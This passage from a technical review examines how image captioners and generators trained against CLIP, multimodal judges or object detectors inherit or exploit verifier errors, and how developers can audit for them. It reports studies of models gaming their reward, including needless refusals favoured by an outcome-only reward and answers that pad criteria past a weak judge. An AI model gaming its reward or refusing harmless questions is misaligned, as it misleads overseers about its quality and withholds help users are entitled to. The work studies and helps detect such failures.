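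A developer would have the untrained policy produce several outputs for each input and have people mark which are right and which are wrong. The developer would then pair right outputs with wrong ones for the same input and count how often the encoder scores the wrong one higher. With 400 independent pairs, the estimate of this selection error is accurate to within about 0.05. Each kind of error needs its own 400 pairs, because an encoder can do well on average and still do badly on one kind.

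*MJ-Bench* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2024) gives a first impression from public data. It tested CLIP on prompts with one better and one worse image, which could differ in objects, attributes, actions, positions or numbers. A pair counted as a tie unless the two scores differed by more than a set margin. CLIP chose the better image in 38.1% of all pairs and in 59.5% of the pairs that weren't ties, which implies that it chose wrongly in about 26% and tied in about 36%. If half the ties count as errors, the selection error is roughly 0.44. By the earlier formula, 1 − 2e, that leaves about an eighth of a perfect verifier's signal.

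*GenAI-Bench* (2024) describes a larger collection of over 40,000 human ratings of images generated from the same prompts. But neither collection shows the mistakes that a particular policy makes, which are the ones that matter in training.

For image generators, an average over prompts can also mislead. When CLIP picks the same photo for both captions, as it often did on Winoground, its selection error is 0.5, the same as random guessing. But if pictures of a dog chasing a cat score higher even when the prompt is "a cat chasing a dog", CLIP is always right on one prompt and always wrong on the other. Those errors don't cancel, because every group of images for the second prompt trains the generator toward the wrong picture. An audit should therefore check whether the errors are scattered or concentrated on particular prompts.

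### The four families of error in each set-up

The experiments on arithmetic and access rules used only text. The predictions below are inferences from those results and from known encoder errors, and they assume plain CLIP or SigLIP as the reward.

| Family | Captioner | Image generator |
|---|---|---|
| Word order | Confusion about who does what stays about as common, but lists and repetition can spread | Draws the same scene for both versions of a prompt, so one version gets worse |
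| Attribute binding | Swapped colours become rarer with two objects and stay with three | Missing objects become rarer, swapped colours mostly stay |
| Number | Large miscounts become rarer, small ones stay or drift towards favoured numbers | Large miscounts become rarer, but printed numbers can spread |
| Negation | True statements with "no" disappear | Excluded objects may become more common |

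Unlike an image generator, a captioner controls its word order, so it can try different orders and keep whatever scores best. The degenerate captions described earlier could arise this way. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) shows that CLIP and SigLIP text encoders give more weight to the beginning of a text. Putting "This is a photo." in front of a caption one to five times made the encoders worse at matching it to its image. A captioner could therefore also learn the milder habit of moving the most recognisable object to the front. This is harmless if it changes "a dog chasing a cat" to "a cat running from a dog", but if it only swaps the nouns, the caption becomes false.

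An image generator cannot change its prompt, so it can only learn which scene scores best for that prompt, which is probably the more familiar scene in most cases. The same could happen with colours. For "a green banana and a yellow car", a picture of a yellow banana and a green car may well score higher than a correct one, because it looks more like the encoder's training images. Where neither arrangement is more natural, as with cubes and spheres, other features such as sharpness determine which picture scores higher, and swapped colours should stay about as common as they were before training.

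A captioner gets a more useful signal about colours, since SigLIP 2 picks the right caption about three times in four when there are two objects. SigLIP 2 is known to wrongly favour captions like "a red cube and a blue cube", but this error probably won't spread to the captioner. A fluent captioner rarely writes such captions, and in the arithmetic experiments, rare triggers that went with bad answers disappeared.

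Both policies should stop making their worst counting errors, as Luo and colleagues' generator apparently did. Small miscounts are harder to predict. If an encoder accepts one extra object but not one missing object, the result for one-sided tolerances suggests that a generator would learn to draw too many. Training can make printed numbers more common only if the generator already prints text sometimes. That seems likely for newer generators, and *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports that some reward models encourage unrequested, garbled text.

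The text results predict that errors on negation will do the most harm, though only to image generators. A captioner that loses reward for writing "no" can stop using the word. In an extreme version of this, Egashira and colleagues rejected every answer in English, and Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then learned to do the sums.

An image generator has to respond to any "no" in its prompt, and it often gets negation wrong even before it is trained against a verifier. In *NegT2IBench*, Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues (2026) tested eleven generator configurations on prompts such as "a red cup" and "a non-red cup". The images were correct 85.0% of the time when the prompt asked for a colour and 31.3% of the time when it excluded one. Across all the prompts, 41.5% of the failed requirements were cases where the image showed what the prompt had ruled out.

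This error is far more common than the phrases that made OLMo collapse, and by definition it goes with bad outputs. It is unclear how consistently the encoder rewards it. Elfatairy's team compared six similarity and reward scores with human labels on 600 images and found that none could detect whether a negated requirement held. The scores could simply be unaffected by negation, in which case training would leave the error as common as before. But an encoder that ignores "non-" and recognises colours well should score the red cup higher nearly every time. Two other results suggest that training may not reinforce the error. Park and colleagues' test with cut-outs from photos found CLIP slightly better than chance, and the "python" error stopped doing harm when the checker rewarded it only half the time.

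### An experiment that would test the predictions

The arithmetic experiment has a fairly direct equivalent for images. An object detector like GenEval's can serve as a nearly exact verifier for simple scenes. Researchers could train one generator on the detector's scores and others on deliberately damaged versions of those scores. One version would score swapped colours the same as correct ones, others would score them higher in 50%, 80% or all of the groups, and another would accept any picture with the right number printed on it. Before training, they would record how often the generator makes each error.

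If the text results carry over, swapped colours should stay about as common under the tied version and become more common under the consistent preference, and the 50% version should do little harm. Printed numbers should spread only in a generator that already prints text.

The next step would be to replace the damaged detector with CLIP. Selection errors measured on the untrained generator's images should then predict which mistakes become rarer and which don't. Prompts with excluded objects are the most useful test, because the results should differ depending on whether CLIP is indifferent to the excluded object or prefers images that contain it. A captioner could go through the same procedure with computer-drawn scenes, where a program can check every caption against a record of what the scene contains. Each version would need several runs and at least two models, because the damage varied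 so much between set-ups in the access-rule experiments.

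## Whether a stronger verifier removes the problem

If a policy learns its verifier's mistakes, the obvious remedy is a verifier that makes fewer. Developers can retrain the encoder on captions it gets wrong, replace it with a larger model that answers questions about the picture, or use an object detector. Detectors have the best results so far for counts, colours and positions, although they miss some errors too. Retraining the encoder helps less than its benchmark scores suggest.

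### Retraining on hard negatives

NegCLIP is the standard example of a stronger verifier. Yuksekgonul and colleagues made it by fine-tuning CLIP on COCO. They added captions with swapped words to each batch, so the encoder could no longer match captions to images just by which words they contained.

*Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* (Li, Huang and Tian, 2026) compares NegCLIP with plain CLIP and with CLIP fine-tuned on COCO without hard negatives. It also introduces MACCO, a method that needs no hard negatives. MACCO hides the words for attributes and relations in a caption and trains the encoder to recover them from the picture, then does the same with parts of the picture. The table gives the percentage of correct choices for small encoders (ViT-B/32).

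| Test | Guessing | CLIP | Fine-tuned on COCO | MACCO | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARO, word order | 20.0 | 54.1 | 49.1 | 76.0 | 91.7 |
| ARO, relations | 50.0 | 58.7 | 64.3 | 73.1 | 80.4 |
| SugarCrepe, attributes | 50.0 | 70.8 | 77.7 | 79.1 | 80.0 |
| SugarCrepe, relations | 50.0 | 68.8 | 71.1 | 77.1 | 73.2 |
| What's-up, spatial relations | 41.7 | 41.8 | 41.4 | 43.2 | 42.1 |

NegCLIP's largest gain is on ARO's word-order test, where a grammar checker can reject the scrambled captions without the picture. On SugarCrepe's attribute tests, ordinary fine-tuning accounts for about three quarters of NegCLIP's gain, probably because SugarCrepe takes its captions from COCO. On What's-up, which tests prepositions such as "under" and "left of", every version scores close to chance. Sammani and colleagues found captions with swapped positions in NegCLIP's training data, so the model did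 have relevant examples to learn from.

The gains are also small on Auto-Comp's pictures, which don't come from COCO. Sbrolli and colleagues found that when the pictures showed two coloured objects on a white background, NegCLIP chose the right caption over the swapped one 60% of the time, compared with 55% for CLIP. TripletCLIP, the best of the three hard-negative encoders they tested, got 64%. SigLIP 2 Base got 73% without hard-negative training, so a developer would gain more by switching to a newer encoder. On the Confusion test, whose wrong captions can also repeat an object or a colour, TripletCLIP improved on CLIP by only 3 points.

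### Oversensitivity to harmless changes

An encoder that learns to reject captions with one changed word may also reject changes that keep the meaning the same. *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* (2024) reports that CLIP models become oversensitive in this way after training on hard negatives, and that plain CLIP is also poor at recognising harmless rewording. Even basic word vectors place "white" closer to "ivory" than to "blue". Adding harmless rewordings to the training data reduces the problem, but the encoders still perform far worse than people.

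Li and colleagues ran this test on MACCO. In one example, the original caption says "brown grass", the false one "blue grass" and the harmless rewording "chestnut grass". MACCO scored the original above the false caption 68% of the time, and CLIP did so 63% of the time. When the rewording also had to score above the false caption, the rates fell to 48.5% and 47.2%, which cut MACCO's lead from about 5 points to 1.3. When the rewording only changed the order of the phrases, MACCO kept more of its lead, with 54% to CLIP's 50%.

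An oversensitive encoder used as a reward would score some true captions too low. This is probably one of the less harmful errors, because the models in the arithmetic experiments switched formats when the checker rejected a common one. A captioner might similarly switch to words the encoder scores highly, such as "brown" for every shade from tan to chestnut, which would make its captions less precise but still true.

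### Retraining on negation

Retraining for negation requires captions that correctly state that something is absent. Park and colleagues used language models to write such captions for their encoder, NegationCLIP. In *TNG-CLIP*, Cai, Thomason and Rostami (2025) generate the captions during training, without a language model. For each image, their program finds the most similar image in the batch and picks an object that only the other image's caption mentions. It then fills in a template to produce a caption such as "There is a dog playing a ball, but not a boy around." This adds only 2.5% to the training time.

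The table shows their results for small encoders on VALSE, where random guessing scores 50%, and on NegBench's multiple-choice questions about COCO photos, where it scores 25%. The NegBench columns split the questions by the type of correct caption.

| Encoder | VALSE | Affirmative | Negated | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 65.2 | 21.9 | 16.9 | 10.0 |
| NegCLIP | 73.2 | 10.0 | 19.8 | 1.8 |
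| CoN-CLIP | 74.2 | 0.05 | 36.7 | 12.0 |
| CLIP retrained by Alhamoud and colleagues | 76.2 | 56.5 | 41.7 | 42.3 |
| NegationCLIP | 80.2 | – | – | – |
| TNG-CLIP | 81.6 | 68.8 | 44.8 | 43.3 |

TNG-CLIP is clearly better than CLIP on every measure but still gets more than half of the negated questions wrong. CLIP scores much lower in this table than in the tests by Alhamoud and colleagues, so the table is more useful for comparing encoders than for judging any one of them.

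CoN-CLIP, an earlier encoder retrained to handle negation, beats CLIP by 9 points on VALSE but almost never picks the right caption when that caption is affirmative. A developer who tested it only on VALSE could end up with a reward that fails on ordinary captions.

Some of the apparent progress on negation comes from better matching of the parts of a query that aren't negated. Sammani and colleagues used a multimodal model to judge search results for NegBench's queries. NegCLIP's top result satisfied the whole query 53% of the time, compared with 40% for CLIP, mainly because it matched those parts more often. Among the results that matched them, the excluded object was absent 86% of the time for NegCLIP and 85% for CLIP.

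They also wrote 900 shorter queries, such as "a supermarket scene with a shopping cart but no cashier". CLIP got 45% of these right, NegCLIP 46%, and the encoder from Alhamoud and colleagues 53%. Sammani and colleagues reached 54% without retraining CLIP. They took the direction that their classifier had learned for spotting negated captions and pushed the text encoder's activations for each query in that direction. This needed only a few thousand captions and no images. The method might suit image generators, since the developer knows in advance which prompts contain a negation, but the experiments covered only image search.

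### Repaired encoders in training

Li and colleagues and Cai and colleagues used their repaired encoders as parts of other models, but did not train a policy against them. With TNG-CLIP's text encoder, 46% of Stable Diffusion 1.5's images included what was requested in the prompt and left out what was excluded, up from 33%. The model avoided unwanted objects more often but also drew fewer of the wanted ones. With MACCO's image encoder, LLaVA-1.5 improved by about one point on attributes and relations and not at all on number. Repairing a model's encoder in this way could remove some inherited errors whatever verifier the developer uses, though the gains for LLaVA are tiny.

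The repaired encoders that have served as rewards are PAC-S++, Self-Cap and CLIP with a grammar head, all from the captioning experiments described earlier. All three made the captions far more readable than plain CLIP-S did, but none of the experiments measured how often the captions swapped attributes or got a negation wrong. A Stanford student course project on keyword replacement found better discrimination but little gain in training.

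Self-Cap succeeded with captioners' own mistakes as negatives, so hard negatives for attributes and number might also work better if they came from the policy. The developer would have to collect new ones as the policy changes, because an encoder retrained on one set of mistakes can still rank captions with other mistakes above correct ones.

### Models that answer questions about the picture

Because a multimodal language model processes the caption's words together with many image vectors, it can more easily check which object is red. A developer can use such a model as a verifier by asking it whether the picture shows what the caption describes. VQAScore, a well-known measure of this kind, is the probability that the model assigns to the answer "yes". ArtifactReward works similarly but uses a question about defects.

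Sbrolli and colleagues tested three multimodal models on the same captions and pictures as the contrastive encoders. The table gives the percentage of correct choices for objects on a white background.

| Model | Colours swapped, two objects | Colours swapped, three objects | Colour Confusion, two objects | Colour Confusion, three objects | Positions swapped, two objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
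| Guessing | 50.0 | 16.7 | 6.3 | 0.1 | 50.0 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 55.2 | 15.5 | 34.3 | 3.0 | 54.3 |
| TripletCLIP | 64.2 | 23.4 | 37.5 | 7.2 | 65.2 |
| SigLIP 2 Giant | 74.0 | 18.8 | 54.3 | 11.9 | 57.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 88.3 | 84.4 | 71.4 | 37.2 | 79.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 89.9 | 89.8 | 66.0 | 31.6 | 82.7 |
| InternVL3 14B | 90.3 | 82.5 | 74.8 | 39.8 | 83.2 |

The gap is largest with three coloured objects, where the contrastive encoders are close to guessing and the multimodal models are right more than 80% of the time. With two objects, InternVL3's selection error is about 0.10, compared with 0.26 for SigLIP 2 Giant. By the earlier formula, $1-2e$, InternVL3 keeps about 80% of a perfect verifier's signal and SigLIP 2 Giant keeps about half.

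Gemma had an advantage, because Sbrolli and colleagues had also used it to remove pictures with the wrong colours or positions. But the other two models did about as well, so this can't explain much of the lead over the encoders. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones probably do better.

The Confusion scores are less impressive. Sbrolli and colleagues conclude that reasoning can't make up for an image encoder that fails to bind repeated attributes. That seems too strong, since the same models handle swapped colours well, and with three objects the correct caption has to score higher than 728 wrong ones. But these verifiers score a false caption above the correct one for at least a quarter of the two-object pictures, while people are right 97.5% of the time, so a captioner could still find wrong captions that the verifiers reward.

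Larger models can also have weaknesses that caption tests don't reveal. For example, LLaVA accepted misspelled text in place of six turtles.

### A weak and a strong judge in training

The clearest comparison of weak and strong judges in training comes from a text-only study. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and science questions. Each question had a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a good answer. Another language model decided which criteria an answer met, and the reward was their share of the total weight.

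The weak judge was GPT-4o mini and the strong judge was GPT-OSS-120B. On answers from the untrained model, the weak judge agreed with a panel of three frontier models on 83% of the medical criteria and 76% of the science criteria. The strong judge agreed with the panel on 92% of the criteria in each field.

Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the judge had just begun to accept during training and measured what share the whole panel rejected. The table shows this share by rubric weight.

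| Judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Stayed at 15–21% | Stayed at 19–28% |

In total, the weak judge wrongly accepted about seven times as many criteria as the strong one. Its false-positive rate before training had been only two to four times as high, so training seems to have widened the gap. The damage also appeared on an outside medical test, where the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the model trained with the strong judge kept improving.

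The mix of mistakes was nearly the same for both judges. Overall, in 36% of the mistakes, the judge accepted an answer that met only some parts of a criterion. In another 35%, it gave credit for something the answer never stated, and in the remaining 29%, it matched the criterion too loosely. An image judge would make a mistake like the first kind if it accepted a picture of only a red cube for "a red cube and a blue sphere". If image judges behave like these text judges, a stronger one would still make this mistake, but less often.

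A strong judge also didn't make up for an incomplete rubric. One model was trained on medical questions with the strong judge. When the panel used the rubric, it preferred this model's answers to the untrained model's for 86% of questions, but without the rubric it preferred the untrained model's answers for 78%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but they were also longer, less relevant and less accurate.

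Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this happened because 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 9% rewarded them for being correct or leaving something out. They ran each setting only once and didn't test this explanation by changing the rubrics. But a reward for image generators could easily have the same gap. For example, GenEval doesn't test whether an excluded object is absent.

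### Object detectors as verifiers

CLIP can't distinguish "left of" from "right of". An object detector marks where each object is, so a program can easily check either relation by comparing coordinates.

For counting prompts in the Flow-GRPO run with GenEval's detector, Liu and colleagues set the reward to

$$r = 1 - \frac{|\hat{c}-c|}{c}$$

where $c$ is the requested number and $\hat{c}$ the number the detector finds. If the prompt asks for four vases, a picture with four earns 1, a picture with three or five earns 0.75, and one with eight earns 0. Unlike CLIP's score, this reliably separates neighbouring numbers, provided that the detector counts correctly.

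As the generator's GenEval score rose from 0.63 to 0.95, counting improved from 0.50 to 0.95, the colours of two objects from 0.52 to 0.86, and position from 0.24 to 0.99. When Savani and colleagues trained the same generator on the CLIP-based PickScore with ordinary Flow-GRPO, counting reached only 0.64 and the colours of two objects 0.59. This comparison favours the detector because GenEval grades the pictures with the same detector that supplied the reward.

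Some of the improvement carried over to tasks the generator hadn't been trained on. A version trained on two to four objects drew five or six correctly 48% of the time, up from 13%. When Liu and colleagues left 20 kinds of object out of training, the overall score for those objects still rose from 0.64 to 0.90. On T2I-CompBench++, a benchmark with quite different objects and relations, the score rose from 0.29 to 0.54 for spatial relations, from 0.59 to 0.68 for number, and only from 0.80 to 0.84 for colour.

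### What the official GenEval rule overlooks

In *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, Zhang and Liu (2026) examined the public version of this trained generator skill by skill. They generated 32 images for each of GenEval's 553 prompts and scored them under two rules. The official rule accepts an image with at least the requested number of each object, except on counting prompts, where extra objects count as errors. The strict rule always requires the exact number, as the full training reward does. The table gives the share of images that passed under each rule.

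| Skill | Official, before | Official, after | Strict, before | Strict, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Two objects | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Counting | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.94 |
| Colour of one object | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Position | 0.23 | 0.96 | 0.16 | 0.94 |
| Colours of two objects | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.37 | 0.79 |

The official rule ignores extra objects, so a picture with a second suitcase can pass when the prompt asks for a purple suitcase and an orange pizza. Before training, 13% of the pictures passed only for this reason, compared with fewer than 3% after training. The official rule therefore understates the improvement and misses some of the remaining errors. Attribute binding is still the weakest skill, with 21% of pictures failing the strict rule.

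For counting and the colours of two objects, training mostly made the generator more often get right what it could already sometimes get right. One image from the trained generator was about as likely to be correct as the image the detector selected from eight made by the untrained one.

On position, by contrast, the untrained generator failed 31 of the 100 prompts in all 32 attempts, but after training it got those 31 right 93% of the time. None of the test prompts had appeared in training, so success on other prompts must have taught it a more general skill. This qualifies the earlier argument that a policy can't improve on a prompt it always gets wrong, because that argument considered each prompt on its own.

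In their own smaller training runs, Zhang and Liu found that this general skill developed late and depended on whether the objects had appeared in training. After 78,000 training images, the generator solved 45% of attempts at such prompts if both objects had appeared, but only 13% if at least one hadn't. So even with a good verifier, errors can remain on objects that the training prompts leave out.

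### Errors that come from the detector

For "a purple bear", the untrained generator drew a purple toy. The detector labels toy bears as teddy bears, a separate category, so it rejected every picture. After training with a KL penalty, the generator still drew the toy and failed all 32 attempts. The generator trained without the penalty learned to draw the animal and always passed. It also learned to draw "a brown orange" as a dried slice. The penalty had preserved reasonable pictures that the detector wrongly rejected.

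Without the penalty, the generator also changed in ways the detector didn't check. Every picture got the same pale background, and different random seeds gave nearly identical compositions. Performance dropped by more than 10 points on ten prompts, compared with one when training included the penalty. For "a white sandwich", the success rate fell from 28% to 3%, but with the penalty it rose to 84%.

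The image-quality scores from Liu and colleagues, described earlier, showed a similar contrast. ImageReward did too, falling from 0.87 to 0.44 without the penalty and rising to 1.03 with it. But the penalty doesn't prevent all side effects, since the pictures for a given prompt still became about a third less varied by Zhang and Liu's measure.

A detector reward appears to remove most errors on small numbers and simple positions, and to reduce swapped colours considerably. This is uncertain because Zhang and Liu used the same detector for training and testing and had no human raters, so any mistake the detector missed would count as a success. Detectors can miss obvious defects, as Grounding DINO does with duplicated limbs.

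Some of the original errors also can't be detected from object positions. A picture of a dog chasing a cat may contain the same two objects in the same places as one of a cat chasing a dog. Negation is easier to check, at least when the prompt excludes an object, because the program could reward pictures in which the detector doesn't find that object.

### The cost per sample

A retrained encoder scores samples as fast as the original, because retraining doesn't change its size. MACCO adds networks during training but removes them afterwards.

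A multimodal model needs more memory, but in the earlier timing example it added only 0.04 seconds per generated image. Captions are usually much quicker to produce than images, so a large judge could take up a much bigger share of a captioner's training time. Mahmoud and colleagues say that their strong judge cost substantially more to run than the weak one, and that this is partly why developers still choose weak ones.

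Zhang and Liu's runs put an upper limit on the time a detector needs per image. Their longest run took 108 hours on a single graphics card for 95,000 images, or about 4 seconds per image. This includes generating the image, scoring it and updating the generator, so detection alone must take less. The larger practical difficulty is turning each prompt into checks. This is easy for GenEval because its prompts follow templates and use 80 kinds of object. For a captioner's free-form sentences, another model would first have to extract the claims, and it could make mistakes.

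A developer can also use a good verifier without training the generator, by generating several images and keeping the one the verifier scores highest. Choosing the best of eight images with the detector recovered 90% of the gain from Flow-GRPO on every skill except position, where it recovered only 41%. Selection requires generating and checking eight images for each one the user receives, and it still favours any mistake that the detector accepts.

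## How to find these errors after training

To find the errors that a verifier misses, a developer needs test cases with known answers, a check that doesn't involve the verifier, and other models to compare with the trained one. A rising reward can't reveal these errors, whether the verifier is CLIP or an object detector.

### Test pairs for each family

The most useful test cases are minimal pairs, meaning two pictures or two prompts that differ only in the property under test.

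| Family | Pictures for a captioner | Prompts for an image generator |
|---|---|---|
| Word order | A dog chasing a cat, and a cat chasing a dog | "a dog chasing a cat", "a cat chasing a dog" |
| Attribute binding | A red cube and a blue sphere, and the same scene with the colours swapped | "a red cube and a blue sphere", "a blue cube and a red sphere" |
| Number | Four vases on a table, and five on the same table | "four vases on a table", "five vases on a table" |
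| Negation | A street without cars, and the same street with cars | "a street with no cars", "a street with cars" |

Computer-drawn scenes are the easiest source of pictures, because the program that draws them can also record the right answer. The test should also include photos, because realistic backgrounds change the error rates.

A model should get credit for a pair only if it is right both times. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) scored pairs this way in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, after training a 3-billion-parameter multimodal model on geometry problems with a reward for correct answers. Each pair has one question and two coordinate plots, with the point the question asks about in a different position in each plot. A model that ignores the plot gives the same answer twice and gets no credit. Over 400 training steps, accuracy on the geometry benchmark rose from 17.5% to about 44%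 in one run and 45% in another, while accuracy on the pairs fell from 45.5% to about 41% in both.

A captioner can leave out the property under test. If training teaches it to stop mentioning colours, its colour errors disappear without any improvement in attribute binding. The developer should therefore count omissions separately and report errors as a share of the captions that mention the property. The same applies to objects missing from generated images. Under GenEval, the strict rule described earlier is the better choice because it also detects extra objects.

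### Comparing three models

The developer runs the test on the starting model, the trained model and a control. The control starts from the same model and trains for the same number of steps, but on a different reward. PickScore and HPS are poor choices for this reward because they are versions of CLIP and probably share its blind spots. An object detector is better for a generator, and question answering about the picture is better for a captioner.

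Next, the developer has people, or a program with the correct answers, mark each output as right or wrong without access to the encoder's score or the name of the model that produced the output. Separately, the encoder scores right and wrong versions of the same output. For captions, the developer can change only the wrong detail and score both versions against the photo. Images are harder to correct, so the developer can compare the encoder's scores for right and wrong images that the generator made from the same prompt.

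The table extends the earlier invented example of a captioner trained on CLIP-S. The last column gives the average CLIP-S of the right version minus that of the wrong version.

| Error | Starting model | Trained on CLIP-S | Control | CLIP-S, right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong main object | 9% | 2% | 3% | +0.10 |
| Left and right confused | 12% | 12% | 5% | 0.00 |
| Imaginary object | 2% | 30% | 3% | −0.02 |
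| Wrong number | 10% | 16% | 15% | +0.01 |

CLIP penalises a wrong main object, and training made that error rarer. Confusing left and right is an inherited error, because its rate didn't change and CLIP doesn't penalise it. The control's lower rate shows that the captioner could have learned the difference from a better reward. Imaginary objects are an exploited error, because they became far more common after training, CLIP gives higher scores to captions that include them, and the control hardly makes this error.

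The miscounts also became more common, but CLIP gives the right number a slightly higher score, and miscounts rose almost as much in the control run. The likely cause is something both training runs share, such as longer captions that mention more numbers.

If the figure in the last column is zero or negative, anyone who looks only at CLIP-S will also miss the error. This is true of both the left-right confusion and the imaginary objects, although one is inherited and the other exploited. Independent labels exposed the same problem in Rajput and colleagues' experiment.

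As a control, Ye and colleagues trained some models with a plain grey rectangle in place of every picture, then tested them with real pictures. These models still made 52% of the benchmark gain of models trained on real pictures, so about half of the apparent improvement in vision didn't require real pictures during training. Three grey-trained models also each failed 45 to 51 of the pairs that the starting model had solved, mostly the same ones. Models trained on real pictures gave many of the same wrong answers, so the training pictures can't have caused those errors.

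### How many outputs to label

Suppose people label 300 outputs from each model and find errors in 10% of the starting model's outputs and 16% of the trained model's. With error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and $n$ outputs per model, the 95% interval for the difference is approximately

$$(p_2 - p_1) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

The square root is about 0.027, so the interval around the 6-point difference is about 0.6 to 11.4 points. Training probably made the error more common, but the true increase could be negligible or could more than double the error rate. Narrowing the interval to 3 points on either side would take about 960 labelled outputs per model.

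In the invented example, 15% of the control's captions were wrong on number. The same formula gives an interval of about −5 to 7 points for the 1-point difference from the CLIP-trained captioner, so the control doesn't rule out that CLIP caused several points of the increase.

Giving both models the same inputs often helps. Suppose the starting model gets 30 of 300 wrong, and the trained model fixes 6 of those and makes 24 new errors, for a total of 48. If $b$ is the number of new errors and $c$ the number of fixed ones, the standard error of the difference is

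$$\frac{\sqrt{b + c - (b-c)^2/n}}{n}$$

which is about 0.018 here. The difference is still 6 points, but the interval shrinks to about 2.5 to 9.5. The formula assumes one output per input from each model.

Several outputs for the same prompt provide less information than the same number of outputs for different prompts. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a mathematics checker's failures on eight answers to the same question. If a generator's errors were equally correlated, 300 images with eight per prompt would provide only as much information as 300 / (1 + 7 × 0.53), or about 64, independent images. Generating one image for each of 300 prompts is better.

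Each error family needs its own sample, so four families and three models require 3,600 labels. Testing four families also raises the risk of a false alarm. Even if training changed nothing, at least one of four independent 95% intervals would exclude zero almost one time in five, so a surprising result in one family is worth checking with a second sample.

### The newly rewarded failure rate

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison with multimodal language models. None of its rewards came from a contrastive encoder, but one has a similar weakness.

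Their main task was to answer harmless questions about pictures and refuse risky ones. They fine-tuned four sizes of Qwen3-VL on example answers, used the results as starting models, and then trained those further with GRPO on one of three rewards:

- The *outcome-only* reward checks whether the model refused, and whether it should have.
- The *answer-aware* reward also counts how many words the output shares with a reference answer.
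- The *evidence-aware* reward adds points for words that name things visible in the picture and subtracts points for words found in neither the picture's list nor the reference answer.

The outcome-only reward encourages needless refusals. On a risky question, refusing earns 3 points and answering loses 3. On a harmless one, refusing loses 1.5 and answering earns 1.5. If a model gives a question probability $p$ of being risky, refusing earns $4.5p - 1.5$ on average and answering earns the negative of that. Refusing is therefore better whenever $p$ is above one third. In the basic training set, 36% of the questions were risky, so a model that couldn't tell risky questions from harmless ones would do best by always refusing.

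A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, judged the outputs. The *reward hacking rate* is the share of the trained model's outputs that the judge classed as hacking, such as needless refusals or answers that ignored the picture. The *newly rewarded failure rate* is the same share, but only among questions where the trained model's output received a higher training reward than the starting model's.

Comparing the two rates shows whether the reward tends to favour the failures, because the rates should be about equal if the failures are unrelated to the reward. In an invented example, the judge classes 90 of 300 outputs as hacking, a rate of 30%. The reward rose on 150 questions, and 60 of the outputs for those questions are hacking, so the newly rewarded failure rate is 40%. Among the other 150 outputs, 20% are hacking.

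Yao and colleagues found a higher newly rewarded failure rate for the smallest and the largest model under both the outcome-only and the answer-aware reward. They conclude that training creates failures. The two rates alone can't establish this, because neither depends on whether the starting model had already failed on the same question. For example, the rewards subtract 0.01 per word, so if the starting model needlessly refuses in 40 words and the trained model does so in 10, the reward rises by 0.3. The refusal then counts as a newly rewarded failure, even though the starting model also failed.

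The paper gives no hacking rate for the starting models, but a second comparison supports its conclusion. The judge rated outputs from before and after outcome-only training on a scale of 0 to 10, and the smallest model's average fell by 0.98. A stricter measure would count exploited errors directly. It would include only questions that the starting model got right and the trained model got wrong, but whose reward rose after training.

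### Results by reward and model size

The table gives the reward hacking rate on 320 clearly harmless or clearly risky questions, in percent.

| Reward | 2 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only | 42.6 | 33.2 | 19.1 | 18.3 |
| Answer-aware | 25.5 | 16.6 | 14.5 | 11.9 |
| Evidence-aware, with keywords | 27.7 | 20.0 | 17.2 | 14.1 |

Larger models and models with the answer-aware reward hacked less, but neither change eliminated hacking. Borderline questions made it more common, raising the smallest model's hacking rate under the outcome-only reward to 48.1%.

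The answer-aware reward improved the average rating at every model size, but the judge rated 26% of the largest model's outputs below the starting model's. Training didn't necessarily make all of these outputs worse, because two answers from an unchanged model would also sometimes get different ratings. Yao and colleagues could have measured how often this happens by comparing the starting model with itself.

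The check for visual evidence rewarded the model for naming things in the picture, but it slightly increased hacking at every model size. Yao and colleagues think the models learned to mention objects without using the picture to answer the question. A contrastive encoder that rewards word lists gives a captioner much the same incentive.

They then tried a model-based check on questions about charts. During training, Qwen3-VL-235B judged whether each answer was based on what the chart showed, and the hacking rate fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that visual evidence helps only if the verifier checks it reliably.

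This is plausible, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. The keyword check and the model-based check ran on different tasks, so the task could explain the different results. The judge used in the chart training also graded the final outputs, so the model may partly have learned to score well with that judge. The differences are also small. For the smallest model, the increase of 2.2 points from the keyword check has an interval of about −5 to 9 if we treat the samples as independent. The increase at all four model sizes makes a real effect more likely, but the models answered the same questions, so their results could share the same chance variation.

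### When a model does the labelling

Yao and colleagues used a model as judge because labeling thousands of outputs by hand would have taken too long. The judge was a Qwen model, like the models it graded, and it compared their outputs with reference answers that another Qwen model wrote. If these models share a blind spot, the reported error rates are too low.

In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) measured how often four judges (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B) missed known errors. They altered good captions, answers and images to introduce errors such as swapped attributes, changed positions, wrong numbers and objects that the prompt had excluded. People then checked the more than 4,000 altered examples. The table gives the range across the judges.

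| How the judge works | Missed errors in text about images | Missed errors in generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Scores one output, basic instructions | 32–44% | 46–55% |
| Compares two outputs on set criteria | 12–16% | 18–26% |

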